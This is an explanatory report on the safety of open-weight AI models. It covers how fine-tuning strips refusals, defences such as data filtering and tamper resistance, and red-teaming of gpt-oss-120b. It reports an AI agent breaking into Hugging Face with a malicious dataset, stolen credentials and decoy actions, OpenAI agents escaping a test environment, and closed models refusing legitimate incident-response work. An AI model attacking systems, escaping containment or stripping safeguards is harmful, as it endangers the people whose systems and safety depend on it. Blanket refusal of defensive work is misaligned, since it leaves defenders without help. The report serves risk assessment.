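The largest models are somewhat protected from misuse because they are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the biggest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Hadley replies that such a group could run a copy stripped of its safeguards as an online service, from a country that tolerates it, and sell access to anyone. Customers would not need the money or expertise required to run the model themselves.

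Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the data are common and harmless, according to evidence that Tse and colleagues cite. A hospital that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on its discharge letters might not notice if the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Although *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, it accepts that fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails with very little computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

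### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to output certain information, but the information stays in the weights, so a little more training can recover it. If the model had never learned the information, an attacker would have to train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model and removed material related to biological weapons before training others.

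The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then flagged training documents containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main dataset. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents. A milder one did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it kept those that a small classifier judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

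O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

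The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the missing material, using 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 rounds of adjustments to the weights. This took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text, which quickly undid a rival safeguard, did not restore the knowledge.

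The defence failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. Someone who has the right papers, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore make up for much of the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could also read the papers without a model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the scientific literature better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

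An attacker could also train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. But a dataset can be copied as easily as a model, so once one attacker had assembled one, others could use it without paying to make their own.

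Filtering training data works better for some harms than for others. It can keep out precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents. Earlier attempts to filter out toxicity had mixed results, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. It is unclear how a developer could filter out hacking without losing the skills needed to defend computers.

These were also small models with no training as assistants, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss found one form of filtering ineffective, and they suspect that the details of the method matter. O'Brien's group also tried to teach the models false biology, but the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

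### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can instead try to protect a model after it has learned the material. One method, called circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with this protection failed to answer the biology questions even when given the answer, so it made up for the main weakness of filtering. But fine-tuning the models and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

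Other methods of this kind have done no better under attack. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The gap is partly due to the different units, since 300 steps at the 16 examples per step used in *Deep Ignorance* come to 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps is far fewer than the 10,000 that the filtered models withstood. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

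Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance can therefore only raise the cost of removing them, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether it can raise that cost enough. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Casper and colleagues found that developers had hardly begun to use these methods. They reviewed the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. The documentation may not cover everything the developers did.

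### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A developer that wanted to offer a full model to approved laboratories and a filtered one to the public would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the largest scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe a way to get both from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, and some work at Anthropic.

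Their method, GRAM, gives each layer of the model a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The core learns from ordinary text. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the core does so only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of what the model learned about virology.

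Roland and colleagues needed a measure of how much knowledge remained. They recorded how well an ordinary model predicted virology text at each stage of its training, and looked for the stage at which it had predicted as well as the altered model does now:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to match the altered model) ÷ (all of the ordinary model's training)

A ratio of 1 means the altered model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means it performs only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The aim is a low ratio for the deleted subject and a ratio near 1 for everything else.

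In a first test on children's stories, a small model kept a ratio of 0.95 on the topics whose modules stayed in, almost the same as separately filtered models, but the ratio fell to 0.61 on one deleted topic. The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, with a fifth as much training, because filtering needed a separate model for each of five combinations of subjects.

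Nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly, and GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With half of the training data unlabelled, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, since it missed every unlabelled virology paper. GRAM left a ratio of 0.60. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the underlying technique, had found the same effect and called it absorption. Once a module starts to specialise in a subject, it also picks up much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

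The test of tamper resistance was much gentler than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens of the deleted material, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say a stronger attacker would probably recover some of the ability. GRAM held up about as well as filtering and much better than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Resistance improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the attack stayed the same size. It was therefore a smaller share of what the larger models had learned, which would make them look more resistant.

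Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, while keeping the full model on its own service for approved users. They did not test such a release, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or works at the scale of the largest models. The method also would not stop a user from giving the published model the text of a virology paper.

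Justin Cappos calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless." That is close to right for trained refusals but too strong for data filtering, which at least forces an attacker to find the missing material and teach it to the model. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found filtering more robust, though it called the techniques for protecting open-weight models immature overall. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss such safeguards.

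### No way to take a model back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards, so the period before release is unusually important. For example, Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that, in a joint test by the British and American government institutes, the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

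At that point Moonshot could still have added filters, retrained the model or delayed publishing the weights. It published them, and TechInformed reported the release along with the institutes' findings.

After release, a developer can still take down its own page, ask hosting sites to remove copies, warn users, or sue people who break the licence. None of these steps reliably reaches someone who keeps the file on a private disk. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

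Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits for models they intend to publish. A closed developer can accept somewhat more risk because it may be able to catch misuse and respond, but an open developer has to get the decision right before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that society cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public, and calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

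Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives a small group access and watches how they use the model. Moonshot could have used its eleven days of hosted service this way. A developer can also keep part of the model on its own servers for a time, so that users need its cooperation to run the rest. However, this slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

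Customers also benefit when a developer can't withdraw a model. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around gpt-oss-120b doesn't have to worry that OpenAI will retire the model, raise the price or give in to government pressure. A closed developer's ability to switch off a dangerous model also gives it power over every customer who depends on that model, which is part of what the signatories of the July letter meant by a single point of failure.

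### When closed models fail

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that closed models are breached too. People use prompts known as jailbreaks to get around their safeguards. Customers retrain them through the developer's fine-tuning service, competitors copy their abilities, and thieves may steal the weights.

Hadley's results in CTC Sentinel give this reply some support. The safest models in his test were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and he concluded that whether a model was open or closed was not what mattered most. Across all the models, describing a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. But he asked each question only once, and all the models except the two stripped versions still had their refusals intact. His results show that some developers of open-weight models train refusals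 well, but this doesn't help once somebody has removed those refusals.

When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can train the model to resist it, add a filter that recognises it, and ban the people who used it. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on every copy that nobody updates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open models may also make closed ones easier to break, because attackers can search a downloaded model for weaknesses without anyone watching and then try them on a similar closed model.

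Fine-tuning services come closer to the open-weight situation. Hadley describes an experiment that removed a commercial model's safety behaviour with ten harmful examples and a few dollars. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect the customer's training data, filter the model's answers, delete the altered copy or close the service. Inspection doesn't always work, because customers can disguise harmful data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such data as an unsolved problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes removing safeguards as far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

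A competitor can also copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The developer can block the accounts that collect the answers, but it can't recall the new model or decide what safeguards it has, because those choices belong to the new model's owner. The new model may not gain all of the original's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at developing exploits.

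A developer whose model weights are stolen loses almost as much control as one that publishes them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. A developer can therefore withdraw a closed model only if it has kept the weights secure. A thief may, however, keep the weights private because they are valuable. This limits how many people can misuse the model, but it also prevents outsiders from studying it or using it for defence.

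## Attackers, defenders and the risk a release adds

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who attack computer systems and people who defend them get the same file. The signatories of the July letter expect defenders to gain more from this than attackers. Their best-known example is a break-in that month at Hugging Face, one of the original signatories.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

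An AI agent attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. It used a malicious dataset to make the company's servers run its code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses a language model to sort its security alerts. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys.

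Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first sent the log to leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June, on Hugging Face's own machines. With AI analysis they finished in hours what would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned never left the company.

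Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks concluded more broadly that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". According to Shivam, the case has become the main example for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 30 companies that Nvidia brought together on 27 July to share security tools.

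The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that no supplier can block. It is much weaker evidence that open weights favour defenders overall, because only the defender used them. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the attacker ran on closed models. To find out whether attackers or defenders gain more from GLM 5.2, researchers would also have to count the attacks that criminals carry out with it.

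Suppliers also chose these refusals and can change them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that relaxes its safeguards for approved customers, and one tier now covers incident response and malware analysis. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval a few days after he registered. That is quick enough for a company that enrols in advance, but too slow for one that first hears of the programme during an attack. Hugging Face's own advice also requires preparation, because companies would have to choose and check a model to run on their own machines before an incident. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against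 safety measures on hosted models".

Some defenders have made the same argument for closed models. When the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos asked it to reverse the decision. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their view that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. They wanted access to a capable model and didn't need its weights for that.

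### Defence against a virus

Amodei's example of a pandemic virus supports the opposite conclusion, because the attack might be quick and the defence slow. Anthropic's post cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and manufacture covid-19 vaccines, to show how long the defence takes.

Designing the vaccine took very little of that time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna had a design within days. US regulators authorised the first vaccines eleven months later, in December, once trials had produced results. Manufacturing and distribution took much longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A better AI model might have sped up the design, but it could have done little about the trials, factories or freezers, none of which an attacker needs.

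This comparison assumes that a model's help is enough for an attacker to produce a working weapon. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), points out that information may not be the main obstacle. An attacker still has to produce the pathogen, which takes laboratory equipment, materials and skill. If a model can explain the theory but can't help when an experiment goes wrong, most amateurs will fail.

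Some defences also work against viruses that nobody has seen yet. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying, governments can stockpile masks, and building owners can filter the air. These measures would reduce the attacker's advantage if enough people adopted them in time. Tests before release can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly defences will be in place, which depends on regulators, factories and public money.

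### What decides who gains

The two examples differ partly in how easily defenders can fix a weakness. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw, and JFrog had fixed it by the end of July. JFrog can send the same fix to every customer at almost no cost, whereas every dose of a vaccine costs money to make and deliver. But customers still have to install the fix, and some are slow to do so, as with the servers that stayed open to Heartbleed for months. When repair is slow, a model that finds flaws for everyone gives attackers a long time to use them.

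The cost of an attack also matters. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, according to Forlini. A human intruder might have given up, but an agent can keep trying at very little cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the prices of several models in a simulated attack on a company network. One long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus.

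Defenders get the same low prices and can attack their own systems to find the weak points first. But an attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to close nearly all of them. Defenders of Anderson's imaginary program with a million rare bugs faced the same problem, and cheap searching does not remove it unless defenders search far more than attackers do.

Defenders also need the means to act on a model's output. Hugging Face had engineers, suitable hardware and authority over its own servers. A small hospital could download GLM 5.2 too, but it may have nobody to run the model, and it can't switch off a scanner midday to install a repair. Delangue is probably right that publishing weights is the fastest way to give defenders outside the biggest companies the same abilities as attackers, but those defenders also need staff and money to turn the abilities into protection. The gap between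 ability and protection is wider in biology, where a private citizen with an excellent model still can't approve or manufacture a vaccine.

Defenders do better if they get a model first. According to Lawfare, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to participants in Project Glasswing, a select group of cyber defenders. They could use it to find and repair flaws before models of similar ability reached everyone else. An open release gives defenders no head start, because attackers can download the model on the same day. But someone has to choose who gets early access, and a small company or a foreign hospital is unlikely to be chosen.

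### Depending on a few suppliers

The signatories of the July letter had a recent example of what they called a single point of failure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to make sure it complied. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* reports that the ban ended after several weeks, and Shivam dates the return of access to 1 July. A security team that relied on Mythos 5 therefore lost it for more than two weeks because of a decision it had no part in. The government could not have taken GLM 5.2 away from people who had already downloaded it.

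According to Forlini, the order came after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. It therefore stopped both attackers and defenders from using Fable, whereas a published model would have stayed available to both.

A company can protect itself against losing one supplier by keeping a contract with another. This would have helped in June, when Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and competitors' models were still available. It would help less if a government restricted several suppliers at once, which was a real possibility, since the Trump administration had also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A downloaded model offers better protection in that case.

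But open-weight models also have single points of failure, such as Hugging Face. The company found no sign that the July intruder had tampered with any public model, but someone who quietly altered a popular one could have reached a very large number of users at once.

The insurance argument supports having some good open-weight models in circulation, but it is little help in deciding whether a developer should publish a particular new one. A hospital that wants a reserve model for its discharge letters does not need one that can develop exploits. Once the hospital has a reserve that works, each further release adds less to its security.

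### Risk with and without the release

A model may help someone do harm that he could have done without it. Somebody who uses gpt-oss-120b to write a fraudulent email could have used another model, or copied an old email. Researchers therefore ask how much harm a release adds, and call this its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The risk a release adds is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If the result is negative, the release makes people safer.

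Imagine that criminals try to break into 1,000 small companies a year, succeed 2% of the time, and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A developer then publishes a model that raises their success rate to 3%. The expected harm rises to $30 million, so the marginal risk of the release is $10 million a year. If the companies use the model to find their own weak points, the success rate might instead fall to 1.5%, and the release would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, to $15 million a year.

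But the model might also make attacks so cheap that criminals try twice as many companies. At a success rate of 1.5%, 2,000 attempts cause $30 million of damage, so the marginal risk is again $10 million, even though each company is harder to break into.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps, which an analyst could apply to the same criminals:

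1. Identify the threat: who would use the model, against whom, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, including what the criminals already achieve with free hacking tools.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, monitoring and backups.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and say how uncertain the answer is.

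Kapoor and his colleagues applied the same procedure to two kinds of harm. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for security flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could run the same searches. For sexual images made of real people without their consent, they found that open models already added considerable risk and that defence looked hard. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to establish how large the marginal risk was. This lack of research is compatible with a large risk as well as a small one, though advocates of open weights sometimes treat it as reassuring.

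### The American assessment of 2024

NTIA used the same idea in July 2024, when it advised the White House on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, helped with biological and similar weapons more than the information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought open weights might help attackers most with phishing and other deception in the near term, and suggested that many hackers might not bother to change their methods. It also listed defensive benefits, such as models that companies can fine-tune to detect threats without sending sensitive data to a supplier. But it added that many developers do their most effective defensive research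 internally, which limits how much of the defensive benefit comes from open weights.

The statement about weapons may no longer be true. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model gave that much help. Because both models were closed, the companies could add filters and monitoring.

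The cyber assessment has become outdated faster. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it described as the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. In the same month UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could complete a simulated attack on a company network, though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and nobody was defending the network. Even at that success rate, this is a more serious capability than writing convincing emails.

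NTIA expected its findings to become outdated and warned that the risks and benefits might shift. Its reasoning has held up better than its findings. An attacker still has to grow a pathogen as well as read about it, and an analyst still has to compare an open-weight model with the tools people already have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability first, so the delay before open models catch up gives some warning. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this delay with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the delay at three months.

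Individual open releases can be much further behind. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, its best model, which it released as a closed product two days later, scores 150.

AISI measured the delay for cyber abilities separately in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM 5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave less weight to the longer attacks because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

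Later estimates disagree on whether the gap is closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*
 puts the newer GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind, using an Epoch AI index of cyber ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because American rules have made it harder for their developers to rent advanced chips and closed developers have become better at preventing distillation. Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer than they are, since the gap tends to be wider on private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

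AISI describes the delay as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws before people can get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software, provided that its owners install the fixes. But even the exceptionally fast covid-19 vaccine programme took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first American vaccine. If a closed model turned out to be useful for making a pandemic virus, and open models followed after the usual delay, defenders would not have enough time to develop a new vaccine.

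The delay is also an average over past releases, and no developer has committed to maintaining it. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A leading developer could eliminate the delay at any time by publishing the weights of its best model.

### Ten small steps

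The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline it is measured against. A developer will naturally compare its new model with those already available, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Say that ten developers publish models one after another, and that each release adds 5% to the risk left by the last. If the risk starts at 100, it is 105 after the first release and 110.25 after the second. After the tenth it is

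100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

so the total has risen by about 63%. All ten developers can truthfully say that they added only 5%.

A regulator that allowed any release adding less than 10% would have let all of them through. One that allowed a total increase of 20% over the original 100 would have stopped the fourth, which brings the risk to about 122. The fourth developer could fairly complain that it had done no more than the first three, and might add that defences had since improved, so the original baseline was out of date. A regulator could meet the second complaint by re-estimating the total risk periodically, counting better defences as well as new releases. The first complaint is harder to answer, because any limit on total risk will constrain whoever releases last.

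Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure for a single developer, which controls only its own release, but the 63% is more relevant to a government whose rule will apply to all ten.

Developers can also compare a release with models that others are expected to publish later. Brookings (2026) argues that American rules penalising open-weight models would cede leadership in them to other countries. If a Chinese company is going to publish an equally capable model next month, an American release this month adds only one extra month of risk. This reasoning is sound when the other release is certain, but two developers can each apply it to the other. Each then counts its own marginal risk as nearly zero and publishes, and together they add a risk that neither counted.

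Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, goes further and argues that American open-weight models could reduce risk by replacing more dangerous ones. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models meet set standards of performance and safety. This could well protect ordinary businesses, which would be less likely to build on a badly made model. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack will look for the most useful model with the weakest safeguards and can keep using it after a safer one is released.

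### The missing measurement

All these calculations depend on an estimate of what people can do with the new model that they could not do before. The rise from 2% to 3% in the example of the 1,000 companies was invented. To get a real figure, somebody would have to measure how well the model breaks into networks, and how much better people do with it than with the tools they already have.

A new release probably adds little risk if an equally capable model is already public, but the developer has to test the new model to show that the two are equally capable. An overall score isn't enough. Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in general ability but was far behind them at developing exploits. A model could also be unremarkable overall but unusually good at virology because its developer had trained it on a lot of biology.

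The comparison also has to include what the model can do after people modify it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open-weight model that works with DNA. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and scientists use them in gene therapy, so the work may have been entirely benign. But an evaluation of Evo as released would not have measured what the altered version could do. A developer who wants to know the marginal risk therefore needs worst-case testing of both its own model and the public model it is compared with.

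Even after good tests, somebody still has to estimate how many people will attack and how well their targets will defend themselves. But a developer that has not tested its model has no grounds for saying that the release adds 5% to the risk, or that it adds none.

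## How open-weight models are red-teamed and what the tests have found

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as useful as possible for a biological or cyber attack, to measure what an attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

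They also found no standard procedure for such tests. The published tests and the 2026 frameworks together suggest seven steps. Developers of closed models can shorten some of these steps because they don't release the weights.

| Step | What an open-weight developer does | What a closed developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attackers | Decides whose skills, money and patience to imitate | Attackers who need the weights, provided nobody steals them |
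| Test the model as shipped | Measures the download's abilities and refusals | Nothing, but it can count its filters as part of the product |
| Test the worst case | Removes refusals and adds skills by fine-tuning | Changes that its service does not let customers make |
| Compare | Sets the result against models people can already get | Some of the detail, because it can still respond after release |
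| Search open-endedly | Gives the model varied work and reads what it did | Nothing |
| Get outside review | Lets independent testers in before release | Nothing, but a later review can still change the product |
| Decide | Publishes, delays or withholds the weights | The need for a final decision, because it can withdraw the model |

Closed developers often do more than this. OpenAI has a version of its closed model o3 that refuses almost nothing, which gives a rough idea of what a determined customer could get from o3 with jailbreaks. A closed developer that doubts it can keep its model from being stolen also has good reason to run the full worst-case test.

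### Choosing the attackers

A test result depends on who is attacking. If a tester with only a web browser and an afternoon fails to get useful help with a virus, that is some evidence that amateurs with little time would fail too, but almost no evidence that a government laboratory would.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good equipment for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They probably made the attacker too strong in one respect, because they gave him OpenAI's own best training methods.

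Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Because ordinary users can download a model after a professional team has removed the safeguards from it, a model developer can't dismiss an attack just because few people could carry it out.

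In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving the assumed attacker vague. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August, proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money, and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's analysis plan before running it. A developer that has specified its attacker in advance can't decide after a worrying result that it was only concerned about amateurs. OpenAI's description of its assumed attacker covers skill, equipment, data, and money, but not how long the attacker would keep trying.

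### Testing the model as shipped

Testers next measure what the model can do as released and which requests it refuses. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm mainly by checking which requests the models refused.

The researchers' results show that testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers retrained the model, it scored higher than the experts.

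A refusal is more informative about a closed model, because customers will meet the same refusal.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on a difficult science test. Hadley's warning that removing refusals often damages the largest models may therefore apply less to skilled attackers.

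For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions from public collections and OpenAI's own. Early experiments showed that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss-120b to spot them. They note that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have.

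They then tested the model on four sets of biology questions. For one set, scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used that did not appear online, and described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The model had to identify the mistake. Training improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in procedures.

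For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a message. They saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test, where the model's score rose by less than the margin of error after training. They also asked it to break into five simulated networks. Without hints, the original model, the retrained model and o3 all failed to break into any of them.

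Other methods added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. Someone searching for flaws in a downloaded program might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before then.

Most of the failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These mistakes were mostly unrelated to hacking, and more training on hacking puzzles did little to correct them.

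### How gpt-oss-120b compared

OpenAI could not intervene after publishing the weights, so Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases. For biology, they compared gpt-oss-120b with the version of o3 without refusals and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For cybersecurity, they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused those tasks. The table gives the results for the retrained gpt-oss-120b.

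| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in existing laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in the scientists' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
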